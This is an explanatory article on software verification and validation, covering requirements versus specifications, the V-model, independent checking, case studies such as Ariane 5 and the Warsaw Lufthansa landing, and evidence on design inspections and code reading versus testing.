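# Verifying and validating software: specification, design review, clean-room development and layered testing

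## What do verification and validation mean, and what are the stages of software assurance?

Software assurance is the practice of building justified confidence that a program does what it should and is fit to use. It includes writing down what the software must do, reviewing the design before anyone builds it, reasoning about the code, running tests, attacking the finished system and letting the customer try it. Most of these practices are decades old. NIST's *Guideline for Lifecycle Validation, Verification, and Testing of Computer Software* (1983), a United States federal guideline, spread the checks over the whole life of a project and allowed managers to add or drop some to suit the project's goals.

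Confidence of this sort needs evidence, though evidence never amounts to a guarantee. Dstl's *Assurance of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomous Systems* (2021), a short guide from the British defence ministry's science laboratory, distinguishes process evidence from product evidence. Process evidence covers which development methods people chose and whether they followed them. Product evidence comes from the software itself, mostly from tests. How much evidence a project needs depends on the likelihood and consequences of failure, and on exposure. Transatlantic airliners, which fly in large numbers for years, need far more evidence than a few machines that run briefly.

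### The basic terms

A requirement states what people need to be true in the world once the system is in use. A specification states what the software must do at its boundary, where inputs enter and outputs leave, precisely enough for a reader to judge whether an output is right. Many engineers use the two words interchangeably, and Easterbrook (2004) notes in *What are requirements?*, a draft textbook chapter, that even the 1998 IEEE requirements standard does not distinguish between them. The difference matters because software can fully meet its specification without meeting the requirement.

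Verification checks a product against its specification, and validation checks that it serves its users' actual need. The software engineer Barry Boehm gave the best-known version of this distinction in *Verifying and Validating Software Requirements and Design Specifications* (1984), with an informal question for each term: "Am I building the product right?" for verification and "Am I building the right product?" for validation. His formal definitions, reproduced in SysML Forum's *How does SysML enable requirements verification and validation*, define verification as establishing truth, or whether the product corresponds to its specification, and validation as establishing worth, or whether it is fit for its mission. Pezzè and Young (2008), in *A Framework for Test and Analysis*, call a system dependable if it is consistent with its specification and useful if it meets its actual goals,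 and a system can be one without the other.

A narrower definition of validation still causes confusion. Course slides from UC Irvine use a definition from the same article by Boehm, in which validation means evaluating, at the end of development, whether the software complies with the software requirements. Under this definition, a team could validate a product against a document without consulting any users.

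Boehm noted that databases and documentation can be verified as well as code, and an outage in July 2024 supports his point. The security firm CrowdStrike sent its customers a flawed update to a configuration file, which crashed 8.5 million Windows systems, many of them in healthcare, banking and airlines. Shaw (2026) paraphrases the company's first analysis in *Correctness, confidence, and context*, a keynote paper on software assurance: CrowdStrike had validated its last code release in February and had released only data that night.

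A fault is a defect in the product, and a failure is the wrong behaviour that a fault causes when the software runs. A fault can exist for years before it causes a failure. Suppose a payroll program divides a bonus by the number of an employee's children. The fault is there from the day someone writes the line, but the program fails only when the firm hires someone who has no children. Testers observe failures and then have to find the faults that caused them. To recognise a failure, they need a test oracle, which is a means of deciding whether a test's output is correct. The oracle can be a clause of the specification, a sum worked by hand, an older program that people trust or an expert's judgement.

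### The world and the machine

A distinction drawn by the British software engineer Michael Jackson helps explain why a program can satisfy its specification and still fail its users. In *The meaning of requirements*, Jackson (1997) separates the machine, which is the computer and its program, from the environment, which is the part of the world where people will install the machine and judge its effects. Requirements concern the environment, but the machine interacts with it only through what Jackson calls shared phenomena, which are events and states that belong to both, such as a keystroke, a sensor reading or the switching on of a motor. A specification may refer only to shared phenomena, because a programmer cannot make software respond to something that never reaches it.

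Facts about the world have to bridge the gap. Jackson's example is a lift. The customer wants the car to come to the floor where someone pressed the button, but the software has no direct reading of the car's position. It can set the direction of the motor, switch the motor on and off, and register a sensor at each floor. The equipment does the rest:

- With the motor on and set to "up", the car starts to rise within 0.2 seconds.
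- The sensor at a floor is on while the car is between 8.25 inches below the floor and 0.25 inch above it.
- A rising car travels another 8 inches after the motor goes off.

So the specification can be: start the motor upwards, wait for the sensor, switch the motor off. The sensor comes on 8.25 inches short of the floor, the car coasts 8 inches, and it stops a quarter of an inch low. Jackson writes E for the facts about the environment, S for the specification and R for the requirement, and puts the relation between them as

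E, S ⊢ R

which means that anyone who accepts E and S can deduce R with no further knowledge of the world. Programmers can then work from S alone. The price of this convenience is that nothing in S reveals whether E is true. If worn parts let the car coast 12 inches, it stops almost 4 inches too high, and the software is still exactly to specification.

Easterbrook describes another of Jackson's examples, in which a false E contributed to a real accident. An aircraft's reverse thrust should be available only when the aircraft is moving on the runway. Software cannot sense that directly, so engineers use sensors that pulse when the wheels turn, and they specify that reverse thrust is enabled if and only if the pulses are on. This specification meets the requirement as long as the wheels turn exactly when the aircraft is moving on the runway. On 14 September 1993, a Lufthansa flight touched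 down very lightly on a wet runway in Warsaw. The flight computer failed to detect the landing, so the pilot could not engage reverse thrust. The aircraft overshot the runway and caught fire, and two people died. The false assumption about the wheels was a major cause among several, and testing the software against the wheel-pulse rule could not have exposed it.

The same gap occurs in ordinary software. Easterbrook's simplest example is a door that should admit only authorised staff. A computer cannot detect who is typing, so the specification is that a valid password unlocks the door, and the requirement is met only if people keep their passwords to themselves. People in an office may do this, but in a care home where residents forget their passwords and share them, anyone can open the door.

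Websites rely on passwords in much the same way, and many add a rule against guessing: "lock an account for thirty minutes after five failed logins within ten minutes". The need is to keep strangers out and let customers in, but the rule is defined only by attempts and times, which software can record. The rule is short enough to follow through every stage of assurance, though it is less complete than it looks.

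### From need to system and back

Shaw builds on Jackson's distinction between the world and the machine. The world contains the need and the requirement, which is only a proxy for the need, while the machine side contains the specification and the system. Confidence in the whole depends on whether the requirement matches the need, the specification matches the requirement, and the system matches the specification, and then on an end-to-end check of the finished system against the need. Shaw also includes the match between each module of code and its own specification, which repeats the check of system against specification on a smaller scale.

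Requirements often omit things people need because much of what they need is tacit. Shaw describes a visit to a chemical plant that had just gathered all its instruments into one control room, which gave the company less control than it expected. Experienced operators had been anticipating trouble by noticing a new smell or a change of sound as they walked through the plant, but now they were sitting in front of screens. Such signals rarely get into a requirements document, since the people who depend on them may never have put them into words.

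The step from requirement to specification fails differently. Shaw's example is a computer-controlled chemical reactor, which the safety researcher Nancy Leveson described in 1986. The requirement told the programmers that the software should keep all "controlled variables" unchanged after any fault. One day the computer had just opened a valve to add catalyst when it received a fault signal. The system engineers had meant process variables such as temperature and pressure, but the programmers had taken "controlled variables" to mean values in the software, such as the setting of the catalyst valve. The software therefore left the valve setting as it was, and the reactor overheated. Jackson finds a similar mistake behind the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, where a panel indicated that a valve was shut when it was open. The indicator followed the current in the electromagnet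 that moved the valve, not the position of the valve itself.

Authors do not agree on what to call the check that would have caught the reactor error. Easterbrook counts it as verification because someone with a precise requirement and a list of facts about the world could settle it by logic. Pezzè and Young use "validation" for comparing the system specification with users' actual needs. The disagreement matters because people do not do the check reliably under either name. Easterbrook observes that they usually do it by hand, if they do it at all, and Shaw considers the match between requirement and specification particularly hard to establish because it takes knowledge of both the world and the machine. Tools are best at checking the match between specification and system. In principle they could also check the match between requirement and specification, but only if someone first wrote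 down the requirement and the facts about the world just as precisely, which Easterbrook considers hard and perhaps expensive.

### The stages and the V-model

In its traditional form, assurance attaches a check to each step of the work.

| Stage | What goes in | Who does it | What comes out | Error it should stop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Requirements | Interviews, observation, knowledge of the field | Analysts with users and domain experts | Requirements, with assumptions about the world | Solving the wrong problem |
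| Specification | Requirements and assumptions | Analysts and software engineers | Required behaviour at the boundary | Ambiguity, contradiction, mistranslation |
| Design and design review | Specification | Designers, then reviewers | Subsystems and units, each with its own specification; a list of defects | Parts that cannot work together or cannot meet the specification |
| Implementation | Unit specifications | Programmers | Code | Slips in coding |
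| Unit testing | One unit and its specification | Usually the programmer | Test results, a repaired unit | Faults inside a unit |
| Integration testing | Several units and the subsystem design | Developers or testers | A working subsystem | Mismatched interfaces |
| System testing | The whole system and its specification | Often a separate test team | A record of departures from the specification | Wrong or missing behaviour of the whole |
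| Red teaming | The whole system and an opponent's aims | People charged with making it fail or misusing it | Attacks that work | Failures and misuse that nobody foresaw |
| Acceptance testing | The delivered system and the users' need | Customer or release authority | A decision to take or refuse it | A system that meets its specification and is of no use |

Some of these stages have stricter variants. The most formal kind of review is an inspection, in which trained readers follow a fixed procedure to examine a design or code without running it. In Cleanroom, a stricter approach to implementation from the IBM researcher Harlan Mills, developers verify their code by reasoning and never run it, while a separate team tests it statistically. Clean-room reimplementation is a different practice, in which people who have not seen the original code rewrite a program from a description of its behaviour.

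Projects seldom go through the stages in the table just once and in order. Pezzè and Young warn against reading their diagram of the stages as a sequence, since a team may specify, design and code in parallel or in repeated rounds. Easterbrook adds that the need also changes during a project, because a user who tries an early prototype usually thinks of new things to ask for.

The usual diagram of the stages is a letter V. The left arm shows the descriptions, from the users' actual needs at the top, through the system specification and the subsystem designs, to the specification of each unit at the bottom. The right arm shows what developers have built, from single units at the bottom, through subsystems and the integrated system, to the delivered package at the top. Each built item is opposite the description it has to satisfy. In Pezzè and Young's version, unit tests compare a unit with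 its specification, integration tests compare a subsystem with its design, and system tests compare the integrated system with the system specification. These comparisons are verification. User acceptance is validation, because it compares the delivered package with the users' actual needs. Reviews compare each description on the left arm with the one above it, so that developers can find design errors before they have code to test.

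Pezzè and Young point out that a detailed design is the implementation when a reviewer compares it with the overall design, but the specification when a tester compares code with it. Red teaming doesn't correspond to any stage on the left arm of the V model, because a red team looks for behaviour that no description covers.

The V-model orders the stages of development and also supports assurance. Dstl explains that in traditional systems, broad statements of intent are refined into precise low-level requirements, and that assurance uses this refinement to connect low-level behaviour, which is easy to test, with the behaviour of the whole system. A passed unit test is evidence about the whole system only if every link in the chain of requirements on the left arm of the V is sound. Shaw cites the safety engineer Philip Koopman's view that machine learning breaks this chain.

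Validation can also begin before the system is finished. A diagram from INCOSE, the professional body of systems engineers, applies both of Boehm's questions to the requirements, the design and the finished system. At the design stage, for example, engineers ask whether they have the right design and whether they designed it right.

### Independent checkers

Large or dangerous projects often have people who did not build the system check it. CMCrossroads' *V & V Lifecycle Methodologies* defines independent verification and validation (IV&V) as verification and validation done by a group other than the principal software managers and engineers, often an outside contractor, and says its purpose is objectivity. Builders have a schedule to meet and a design to defend, so they have reasons to interpret doubtful results favorably.

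Even an honest builder who misreads a specification while writing the code will misread it again while writing the tests. If asked to test their own work, the reactor programmers would have triggered a fault, confirmed that the valve setting had not moved, and recorded a pass. A second reader might have interpreted "controlled variables" differently, and the disagreement would have revealed the ambiguity before it showed up in the running reactor.

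Checkers who are independent of the builders can still miss an error that both groups inherit, such as a mistake in the specification. An outside team that tested the Lufthansa aircraft's software against the wheel-pulse rule would have passed it. Finding the error takes someone who questions the rule itself, with access to pilots and knowledge of wet runways. IEEE's 2004 standard for verification and validation lists analysis, review, inspection and assessment alongside testing, but CMCrossroads complains that independent verification and validation (IV&V) is often reduced to testing alone. A team that only tests can check whether the system matches its specification, but has to assume the specification is right.

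## What must a specification provide, and how much may it change?

The login rule quoted earlier, "lock an account for thirty minutes after five failed logins within ten minutes", is ambiguous despite its three numbers. Two competent programmers could build different systems from it, and a tester would have no grounds for calling either wrong.

The ten minutes could mean a fixed window or a sliding one. With a fixed window, the software counts failures from 9:00 to 9:10 and then restarts at zero, so a stranger can make four guesses at 9:09 and four more at 9:10 without locking the account. With a sliding window, the software looks back ten minutes from each attempt, so the stranger's fifth guess locks it. The rule also leaves open whether a successful login clears the count. If it does, each login by the customer gives a guesser a fresh start. If it doesn't, a customer who mistypes four times,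 gets in, and then mistypes once on her phone is locked out.

The most important choice is whether to count wrong passwords by account or by internet address. If the software counts by account, anyone who knows a customer's account name can lock her out by entering five wrong passwords every half hour. If it counts by address, a guesser with a hundred addresses gets 400 guesses at one account every ten minutes. Both are fair readings of the rule, but they balance keeping strangers out against letting customers in differently. A programmer who picks one without asking is making a decision that belongs to the website's owners.

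### The rule as states and transitions

One way to remove the ambiguity is to write the rule as a state machine, which lists the states an account can be in, the inputs that can arrive, and the response and next state for each combination. Suppose the owners choose a sliding window and one count per account, which resets to zero after a successful login. A failure at time *s* counts at time *t* if *t* − *s* is less than ten minutes. Attempts on an account take effect one at a time, in the order the database receives them.

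| State of the account | Input at time *t* | Response | Next state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open | Right password | Admit | Open, no failures on record |
| Open | Wrong password, at most three earlier failures count | Refuse | Open, this failure added |
| Open | Wrong password, four earlier failures count | Refuse and report the lock | Locked until *t* + 30 minutes, no failures on record |
| Open | Any password, but the password store gives no answer within five seconds | Refuse and ask the user to try later | Unchanged |
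| Locked until *u* | Any password, *t* earlier than *u* | Refuse without checking it, and report the lock | Unchanged |
| Locked until *u* | The clock reaches *u* | None | Open, no failures on record |
| No such account | Any password | Refuse, as for a wrong password | Unchanged |

A tester can now work out the correct result before running the program. Suppose someone enters wrong passwords at 9:00, 9:02, 9:04, 9:06 and 9:10. At 9:10 the first failure is exactly ten minutes old and no longer counts, so the account must stay open. Another wrong password at 9:11 makes five that count, so the account must lock until 9:41.

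The row about the password store covers a case that specification writers easily forget. *Checklist for Safety Critical Systems*, by Jaffe, Leveson and colleagues, begins with two questions about such cases. Does the specification define a response to out-of-range values for every input? Does it define what the software does when an expected input never arrives, including how long the software waits and when it starts counting? The checklist is meant mainly for control systems, but the questions apply equally to websites.

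### Consistency, completeness and traceability

A specification is consistent if it never requires two incompatible responses to the same input in the same state. A rule on another page that a customer with the right password can always log in would contradict the table for every locked account. A specification is complete if it gives a response for every input in every state. Both properties are much easier to check in a table than in a sentence, because a reader or a program can go through the combinations and look for overlaps and gaps.

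Such a check covers only the inputs that somebody thought to list. The table has no row for a customer who resets her password by email while her account is locked, and its layout doesn't reveal the omission. A complete table can also specify a bad rule. After five wrong passwords, the system reports a lock for a real account but not for an invented one, so a stranger can find out who is a customer. Someone who makes four attempts every ten minutes never triggers the lock and gets 576 guesses a day. Whether that is tolerable depends on how customers choose their passwords, which the table doesn't show.

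Traceability is the ability to follow a requirement forwards to its design, code and tests, and backwards from a test to the need behind it. Arief, Akarma and colleagues (2026) write in *Integrating High-Level Requirements to Low-Level Tests with Machine-Readable V&V Specifications* that, in practice, the requirements are in a tender document or a ticket system, the tests are with the code, and engineers reconstruct the links by hand, if they keep them at all. Links kept by hand go out of date, and engineers then struggle to say which requirements have no test.

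Arief and colleagues built an open-source tool, VNVSPEC, to make the links part of ordinary work. A developer tags a test with a requirement's identifier, and if a requirement that calls for testing has no linked test, the tool marks it inconclusive instead of passed. It also flags vague terms such as "fast" and "user-friendly", but this check would not flag the original login rule, which contains none. Its developers run the tool on its own specification, which has 36 requirements and 449 tests. This is evidence that the tool works, but little evidence that it would help a team that had not built it.

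### How much harm do specification errors do?

In 1993 Robyn Lutz examined why so many safety-critical errors come to light late in a project. She studied software errors that integration and system testing had uncovered on two NASA spacecraft, Voyager and Galileo, and that could have had significant or catastrophic effects. There were 87 on Voyager and 122 on Galileo. She traced each one from the fault in the program to the human error behind it, and from there to the weakness in the process that had made the error likely. A later summary of her paper, *Analyzing software requirements errors in safety-critical embedded systems* (2017), gives her four categories of fault:

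- Behavioural faults, where a function was present but did not do what the requirements called for, made up 52% of the safety-related errors on Voyager and 47% on Galileo.
- Operating faults were omissions, often of a check that incoming data was reasonable.
- Conditional faults were nearly always a wrong value in a condition or limit, and 73% of them were safety-related.
- Interface faults were wrong interactions with other parts of the system.

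Most of the interface faults came from poor communication between teams, often between software developers and systems engineers. In the other categories, the main cause was that developers had failed to recognise or understand a requirement. In nearly half of those safety-related cases, the requirement was missing from the specification, so comparing the code with the specification could not have revealed the error.

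The data cover only errors that testing caught before launch on two spacecraft from one agency, and assigning a cause to each error takes judgement. Lutz's comparison within these projects is therefore more informative than the raw counts. The safety-related errors came mostly from inadequate requirements, while the others more often came from the design phase. She recommended formal notations alongside ordinary prose, early attention to hazards and interfaces, and plenty of informal talk between teams.

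The chemical reactor that Leveson described shows how a careful reader can miss an error of this kind. The programmers took "controlled variables" to mean values in the software. Under that interpretation, the rule was consistent and covered every fault, so a check for contradictions and gaps would have missed the error. A table of states might have exposed it, because its author would have had to write a row for a fault that occurs while the catalyst valve is open. An engineer who read "leave the valve open" in that row would probably have objected.

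### Does assurance need a stable specification?

A specification can meet or fail each of four conditions separately. People often treat these conditions as one when they say that software cannot be assured against a changing specification.

- It exists. Someone has stated the required behaviour in a form that others can consult.
- It is independent of the implementation. If a programmer writes the login table by reading the finished code, the code will match it, mistakes included, and the match is evidence of nothing except accurate copying.
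- It decides whether a given output is right. The one-sentence login rule exists and is independent of any code, but it cannot tell a tester whether four failures at 9:09 and one at 9:10 should lock the account.
- It changes only under control. Somebody with the authority to do so approves each change, and the people who build and test the system learn of it.

None of these requires a specification that never changes. A check needs a fixed version only until it is finished, and its result is evidence about one version of the code against one version of the specification. Problems arise when either changes and people keep relying on the old result.

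Traditional projects guard against this with a baseline, a version of the specification that all parties have approved and nobody may alter without a formal request. Before anyone approves a request, engineers do a change-impact analysis, following the trace links from the clause in question to the design, code, tests and manuals that depend on it. After the change, they repeat the checks whose results it may have invalidated, and usually some others in case the analysis missed something.

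Suppose the website's owners extend the login window from ten minutes to fifteen. Only one number in the code changes, but the test with wrong passwords at 9:00, 9:02, 9:04, 9:06 and 9:10 now has a different correct result, because the failure at 9:00 still counts and the account must lock at 9:10. If nobody tells the testers, correct code will fail the old test, and a programmer in a hurry may wrongly change the code to pass it. For a similar reason, Lutz recommends that projects communicate changes to the development and test teams. A change that seems to concern one component often affects others later.

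Impact analysis covers only recorded links. Shaw recounts a case from Lewis Binns, who works on software that measures wafers in semiconductor manufacturing. His component collected data for internal use. When the process changed, he changed the data, and other teams complained because their programs had come to depend on his unpublished data. Even fixing a bug could cause trouble, because a team that had already compensated for it would then be overcompensating.

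Agile development, a family of methods in which teams deliver software in short rounds and expect requirements to change, replaces much of this paperwork with automation. The specification becomes a set of short requests with acceptance criteria. In behaviour-driven development, one of the practices that Arief and colleagues discuss, a team writes each criterion as a structured sentence and links it to an automated test. A criterion for the login rule might be "Given four failed logins in the last ten minutes, when the customer enters a wrong password, then the account locks for thirty minutes." Version control keeps every earlier state of the code and tests, so it partly serves as a baseline. A server reruns the tests whenever a developer submits a change, which makes re-verification routine, and developers can see much of the change's impact from which tests fail.

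This handles frequent change far better than a committee can, but it relies heavily on the tests. Each test settles one example, and a set of examples can leave the cases between them undecided, as the one-sentence rule did. The tests can also easily lose their independence from the code. If a programmer copies the code's output into a test as the expected result, the test records what the software does but gives no evidence that the software should do it.

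### Ariane 5 flight 501

The first Ariane 5 rocket flew on 4 June 1996 and exploded about 40 seconds into its flight sequence. It is a standard example of a software failure, and it suggests that a stable specification is not necessarily a safe one. According to the Ariane 5 Inquiry Board's *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996), the failure began in the inertial reference system, which measures the rocket's attitude and movement. The system's software was practically the same as on Ariane 4, and Furniss reported at the time that the unit had flown on 57 successful launches of that rocket.

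Part of that software aligned the unit before launch and kept running for 50 seconds after flight mode began. The requirement to keep it running was more than ten years old. On earlier Arianes, this let the crew restart a countdown that had stopped in the last seconds, without waiting 45 minutes or more for a new alignment. They had used the feature once, in 1989. Ariane 5 had a different preparation sequence and did not need it, but the project kept it for commonality, presumably because changing software that worked seemed unwise.

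The alignment function calculated a value related to the rocket's horizontal velocity. That velocity built up five times faster on Ariane 5 than on Ariane 4, according to inquiry findings that Eachus reposted in an online discussion. The software tried to convert the value from a 64-bit number to a 16-bit integer, but it exceeded the integer's maximum of 32,767. Engineers had earlier found seven variables at risk of this kind of error. They protected four and left three unprotected, including this one, because they had set a limit on the processor's workload and believed that the three were physically limited or had a large margin of safety.

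The specification required the unit to report any such error, store the details and shut down its processor, and the unit did so. The backup, which had identical software, had shut down 72 milliseconds earlier. The main computer then read the failed unit's diagnostic pattern as flight data and swung the nozzles to full deflection, and the rocket broke up.

This specification met the four conditions rather well. It existed, the supplier worked from it, and it gave a definite response to the error. Its contents were also under a kind of control, since the partners had agreed to leave the Ariane 5 trajectory out of it and contractors at several levels had shared in deciding which variables to protect. That control was weaker than it looked, because the Ariane 5 Inquiry Board found no justification in the source code for leaving some variables unprotected, and the volume of documentation hid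 the assumption from outside reviewers. But the rocket had changed, and controls that apply only when somebody edits a document won't catch that.

Leaving the trajectory out of the specification also weakened the testing. The supplier tested the unit rigorously against its environment, but never against the countdown, flight times and trajectory of Ariane 5. A ground test with simulated acceleration signals was feasible and would have exposed the fault. The Ariane 5 Inquiry Board gives this omission as the main reason nobody ran one. Full-flight simulations could also have exposed the fault, but in 1992 the project decided to run them with software stand-ins instead of the real units. The board accepted the technical arguments for this, but saw a definite risk in assuming that previous use on Ariane 4 had validated the equipment.

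Gérard Le Lann, a researcher at the French institute INRIA, reads the inquiry as blaming poor software engineering. In *The Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996), he argues that the real faults came earlier, in how the project captured the requirements and the environment and in how it sized the computing system. In his approach, engineers first state the problem with quantities such as horizontal velocity left open, and prove a design for it. They then fill in the values for a particular rocket and use them to derive the sizes of the data structures. They may reuse an old design only if the new problem is no harder than the one it solved. Le Lann had an interest in the argument, since his own project had developed a method of this type, and he concedes that such methods were too recent to blame the engineers for not using them.

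The two accounts are closer than Le Lann suggests, because the inquiry also objected that the specification did not state the limits of the chosen implementation. In Jackson's terms, the limit on horizontal velocity was part of E, the facts about the environment, and nobody had written it down where an Ariane 5 engineer would have to compare it with the new trajectory. If someone had, the reuse could have triggered re-verification even though the specification had not changed. ESA's *The Inquiry Board's Recommendations* lists, among other measures, switching off the alignment function after lift-off, running complete simulations with as much real equipment as feasible, and never letting a sensor stop sending its best estimate.

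### Partial and evolving specifications

Some writers think the traditional picture requires a complete, fixed specification, which real projects never have. The computer scientist Meir Lehman, who studied how large programs change over time, distinguished programs that a specification can define completely, such as one that computes a mathematical function, from programs embedded in human activity. People have to keep adapting the second kind or it becomes less and less satisfactory, and installing it changes the activity it was built to serve. For example, once password guessers learn about the lock in the login rule, they can switch to trying one common password on thousands of accounts, which a count kept per account will not stop.

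Spacecraft engineers report something similar, though they have more reason than most to settle everything in advance. In *Ongoing Requirements Discovery in High-Integrity Systems*, Lutz and Mikulski (2004) write that people keep discovering requirements for many complicated or embedded systems during deployment and afterward.

Shaw proposes replacing the ideal of a complete, static and rigorous specification with what she calls credentials. A credential is a set of entries, each giving an attribute of the system, a value for it, and that value's credibility and provenance (where it came from). In her example the attribute is latency, the delay before a system responds. One entry records a requirement of at most 10 milliseconds 90% of the time. Others record 8 ± 2 milliseconds from a benchmark, with high credibility, and 9 ± 5 milliseconds from observation, with low credibility. Entries may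 be missing, disagree with one another or change as people learn more. The owners of the website could keep a credential for how often customers lock themselves out, with one entry for the rate they are willing to accept and another for the rate in last month's logs.

Shaw's proposed framework has not been tested. Shaw leaves open how a project should choose which properties to assure and which techniques to use, and the catalogue of techniques needed to make that choice does not yet exist. It is also unclear how much an entry based on "human judgment" with "medium" credibility would help a tester who has to pass or fail a release.

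Even so, Shaw's scheme keeps more of the traditional conditions than its rhetoric suggests. Provenance protects independence by separating required values from measured ones, and a team that lets a measurement overwrite a requirement has lost its standard. Control over change matters more when entries change every week, and Shaw wants provenance to record dependencies as well, so that when a value changes, everything that relied on it can be updated. The other two conditions still apply, but to each property separately. A project can have a written, decisive limit on latency but only an expert's opinion on ease of use. It can then claim tested confidence in its latency, but has to admit that it has none in its ease of use.

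## How well do design reviews find errors?

Design reviewers look for faults before anyone builds on the design. They can also question the specification itself, whereas tests derived from the specification only check whether the software meets it. A good review may therefore catch the missing requirements that Lutz found behind many spacecraft errors, depending mostly on how closely the reviewers read.

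### Fagan's inspection

Michael Fagan of IBM set out the best-known formal review procedure in *Design and code inspections to reduce errors in program development* (1976). A team of four is usually enough: the designer, the coder who will implement the design, a tester, and a trained moderator, preferably from an unrelated project. Fagan lists five operations and leaves planning to the moderator, though later descriptions usually count planning as a separate step.

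| Step | What happens | Rate for a design | Rate for code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planning | The moderator arranges the team, the material and the meetings | None given | None given |
| Overview | The designer explains the design to the team | 500 lines an hour | Not needed |
| Preparation | Each member studies the documents alone, with checklists and a ranking of the faults that recent inspections found | 100 lines an hour | 125 lines an hour |
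| Meeting | A reader goes through the material aloud while the team looks for faults | 130 lines an hour | 150 lines an hour |
| Rework | The designer or coder fixes the faults | 20 hours per thousand lines | 16 hours per thousand lines |
| Follow-up | The moderator checks that every fault has been dealt with | None given | None given |

These rates are for systems programming, and Fagan considered them conservative. At these rates, a team of four takes about 8 person-hours for the overview, 40 for preparation, 31 for meetings and 20 for rework per thousand lines of design, or roughly 100 in all.

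The reader at the meeting is usually the coder, who explains in his own words how he will implement the design and covers every branch at least once. The designer is there to hear any misunderstanding. The team records each fault, classifies it as something missing, wrong or extra, and moves on without looking for a solution. Sessions last at most two hours because people find fewer faults after that. If rework changes more than 5% of the material, the team inspects all of it again.

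Programmers fill all four of Fagan's roles, so a team could follow the procedure exactly and still miss an error like the one in the chemical reactor example, which required knowledge of reactors to notice.

Fagan's main study followed part of an operating system that three programmers designed and 13 coded. Inspections raised coding productivity by 23%, even after he counted the time they took. The design inspection saved 94 programmer-hours per thousand lines and the code inspection saved 51, but a third inspection, after unit testing, took 20 hours more per thousand lines than it saved. In later testing, the inspected software had 38% fewer errors per thousand lines than a sample reviewed in walk-throughs. These are less formal group reviews, which the person who produced the work usually leads.

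The insurer Aetna tried inspections on a COBOL program of 4,439 lines. Inspections found 38 errors per thousand lines and unit testing another 8, and nobody found any more in acceptance testing or six months of use. Fagan reports that inspections found 82% of the errors. The project took 46.5 programmer-days, compared with the 62 that the company's software had estimated.

These comparisons can't show how much of the improvement came from inspection. The 38% figure compares two samples of software, which may have differed in difficulty or in the skill of their programmers. Inspections also differed from walk-throughs in several ways, including trained moderators, fixed roles, checklists and follow-up, so the figure doesn't show which of these helped. The 82% figure leaves out errors that nobody ever found. Fagan worried that programmers might have done better because they knew they were being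 studied, so he took a later sample from ordinary production to check. He also warned that the IBM results could not represent every situation. He later acquired a commercial interest in the method, and by the time of *A History of Software Inspections* (2002) he was president of Michael Fagan Associates.

### Making reviewers work

A review is adversarial when the reviewers' job is to show that the design will fail, and when approving it takes as much work as objecting. Many design reviews are closer to sign-off meetings. *Active Design Reviews* (Parnas and Weiss, 1985) describes the usual pattern. Reviewers, many of them administrators with no training in software, receive a mass of documents three or four weeks ahead and read what they can. The designers then give a tutorial, and a round-table discussion produces a list of suggestions. No reviewer is responsible for a particular part of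 the design, so one who hasn't understood it can avoid embarrassment by saying nothing.

Parnas and Weiss developed their alternative at the US Naval Research Laboratory while redeveloping the flight software of the Navy's A-7E aircraft. The designers write questions that reviewers can answer only by using the design documents. One question about each function was "Which assumptions tell you that this function can be implemented as described?" If the designers had asked only whether such an assumption existed, a reviewer could have answered yes without reading the documents. Other questions may ask the reviewer to write a short program that uses the design.

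For the login rule, a passive question would be "Does the table cover failed logins correctly?" An active version would be "Failures occur at 9:00, 9:02, 9:04, 9:06 and 9:10. Which row applies at 9:10, and why?" To answer, a reviewer has to decide whether a failure exactly ten minutes old still counts.

Each reviewer gets questions suited to what they know. For the part of the A-7E software that handled the aircraft's devices, device experts, who didn't have to be programmers, checked whether the design's assumptions would hold for any likely replacement device. Avionics programmers checked whether the assumptions agreed with the functions, and the designers thought these programmers might even review better if they knew little about the particular devices. After reading the answers, the designers met reviewers individually or in small groups and could ask them to defend what they had written.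 A few people also reviewed the whole design, in case the designers had failed to ask about something.

The method depends on designers listing their assumptions. One module had a function that reported whether the aircraft's system was in a given mode, and its designers listed the assumption that mode changes could be treated as instantaneous. If they had left that out, a reviewer comparing the function with the list should have asked what it would report halfway through a change. Ariane 5's reviewers had no such list for the limit on horizontal velocity.

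Parnas and Weiss say they found many more errors than a conventional review would have, but they give no measured comparison. Their reasons for expecting the method to work are convincing, though they provide little evidence of how well it works.

Perspective-based reading applies a similar idea to the readers' roles. One person reads a requirements document as a tester, another as a developer and another as a user, each following instructions for that role. The tester might derive test cases from the login table and notice that it leaves a boundary unclear. The user might notice the missing row for password resets. Giving readers different tasks is meant to help them find more errors as a group than the same number of people reading in their usual way.

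*Active design reviews*, a page of University of Washington course notes, repeats two rules of thumb from Boehm and Victor Basili, a software researcher at the University of Maryland. Peer reviews catch about 60% of defects, and perspective-based reviews catch 35% more than undirected ones. These figures summarize varied experience, so they aren't a reliable way to predict what a particular review will find.

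### Reading against testing

Early experiments found little difference between reading code and testing it as ways to find errors. In one, which Glenford Myers published in 1978 as *A controlled experiment in program testing and code walkthroughs/inspections*, 59 experienced professionals looked for errors in a small program using seven methods. Walkthroughs and inspections did about as well as testing on a computer. Pairs who tested separately and then pooled their findings got the best results for the money. Individual results also varied enormously, which makes any small comparison of methods hard to trust.

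Basili (1997), in *Evolving and Packaging Reading Technologies*, suggests that people in the early experiments had simply read, without a defined technique. He and Richard Selby had set out to compare specific techniques in a study with 32 professional programmers and 42 advanced students, which Basili and Selby (1987) published as *Comparing The Effectiveness of Software Testing Strategies*. The techniques were:

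- Code reading by stepwise abstraction. The reader works out what each small group of statements computes, combines these into a description of the whole program, and compares that with the specification.
- Functional testing. The tester divides the possible inputs into valid and invalid classes using the specification, and tests at the boundaries between them.
- Structural testing. The tester chooses inputs until every statement in the program has run at least once.

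The professionals worked on a text formatter, a plotter and a small database, each 145 to 365 lines long. The researchers had seeded them with 9, 6 and 12 faults respectively. Each person used every technique and worked on every program, so differences between people and between programs were less likely to distort the comparison.

Among the professionals, code reading found more faults than functional testing, which found more than structural testing. Reading also found the most faults per hour. It was better at finding faults in the interfaces between parts, while functional testing was better for faults in control flow. In one group of students, reading and functional testing found similar numbers of faults, and in the other group the three techniques didn't differ reliably.

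According to Basili, the readers correctly estimated that they had found about half the faults, while the functional testers wrongly thought they had found nearly all of them. Over 90% of the participants still said afterwards that functional testing had worked best. Testers see a program give right answers repeatedly, which is reassuring even when the remaining faults are in cases nobody has tried.

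The programs were far smaller than most real systems, and the participants read code rather than designs. However, a design usually can't be run, so there are fewer ways to find errors in it other than reading.

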